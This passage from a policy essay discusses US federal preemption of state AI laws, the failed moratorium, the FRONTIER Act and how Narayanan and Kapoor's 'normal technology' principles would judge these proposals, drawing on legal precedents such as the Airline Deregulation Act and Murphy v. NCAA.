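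Fu and Phillips-Robins thought in September 2025 that AI had not reached this point. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but many were narrow or barely regulated anyone. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and sixteen had set up bodies to study AI. Only Colorado had put broad duties on developers. The figure of a thousand bills is less alarming given that most bills never become law and many that do are harmless to industry. By mid-2026, though, California and New York had passed laws on advanced models, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described a similar Illinois bill as awaiting signature. A bargain now looks more like past ones than it did when the Senate rejected the moratorium.

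The best precedent for deregulators is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Congress reduced federal control over fares and routes and stopped the states from regulating them. Passengers gained from the competition that followed, but the federal government continued to regulate safety. A comparable AI law would let companies choose their own products and prices, while federal officials still checked whether the products were dangerous.

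A moratorium that only forbids state AI laws might also be unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to pass laws and that preemption has to regulate private actors. The Court said the Airline Deregulation Act met this test because it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares. Supporters of an AI moratorium could claim that it gives developers a similar right. Making the moratorium a condition of federal money, as the Senate's version did, is probably safer because a state can refuse the money.

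State legislatures can also make mistakes. Colorado's first AI act may have been one, but the state corrected it in time. A similar mistake by Congress would affect companies in every state until Congress acted again.

### What the normal-technology program implies

What Narayanan and Kapoor would think of these bills is a matter of inference from their principles.

The normal-technology program gives strong reasons to oppose the 2025 moratorium. Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators to share oversight, and the moratorium would have stopped the most active ones, the states, from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It would also have prevented researchers from gathering useful evidence. Colorado and California, for instance, will soon have different rules on automated decisions. Researchers could compare the results and learn which approach catches more mistakes, but only if both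 states can enforce their rules.

The principles of the normal-technology program allow some national standards. Writing a different version of the same safety plan for each state would take staff time away from safety work, and a single rule can still have many enforcers. When Congress standardized nutrition labels in 1990, it let the states enforce the federal rules but not change them. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar arrangement, and a supporter of the normal-technology program could accept it if it were harder for the federal government to put a state's lawsuit on hold.

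Narayanan and Kapoor would probably like the bill's audits and incident reports, since they have supported both. They should be much less comfortable with its standard for judging a developer's safety measures. Assessors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, based on the probability and size of each. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. An assessor could more easily check whether a company had tested its shutdown procedure or fixed a known security flaw.

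The emergency power would meet two of their three criteria for an extraordinary measure, because it is precautionary and restricts a developer for harm that someone else might do. It would not meet the third, bypassing normal lawmaking, because Congress would have created it and courts could review it. They might prefer it to the improvised order of June 2026 but still oppose creating it.

Whether they should prefer a federal floor or ceiling is less clear. A floor lets state regulators respond to harms that Congress did not foresee, but it also lets one large state impose a badly designed rule on developers everywhere. A ceiling limited to catastrophic risks, with an end date like the one in the June draft, would be a reasonable compromise. States would still deal with the harms they are best placed to see, and Congress would have to look at the evidence before renewing the ceiling.

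Accelerationists who mainly want uniform rules can support something like the FRONTIER Act, which Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised as "light-touch" in Trahan's collection. Those who supported the moratorium but reject any federal duties in exchange for preemption wanted deregulation from the start.
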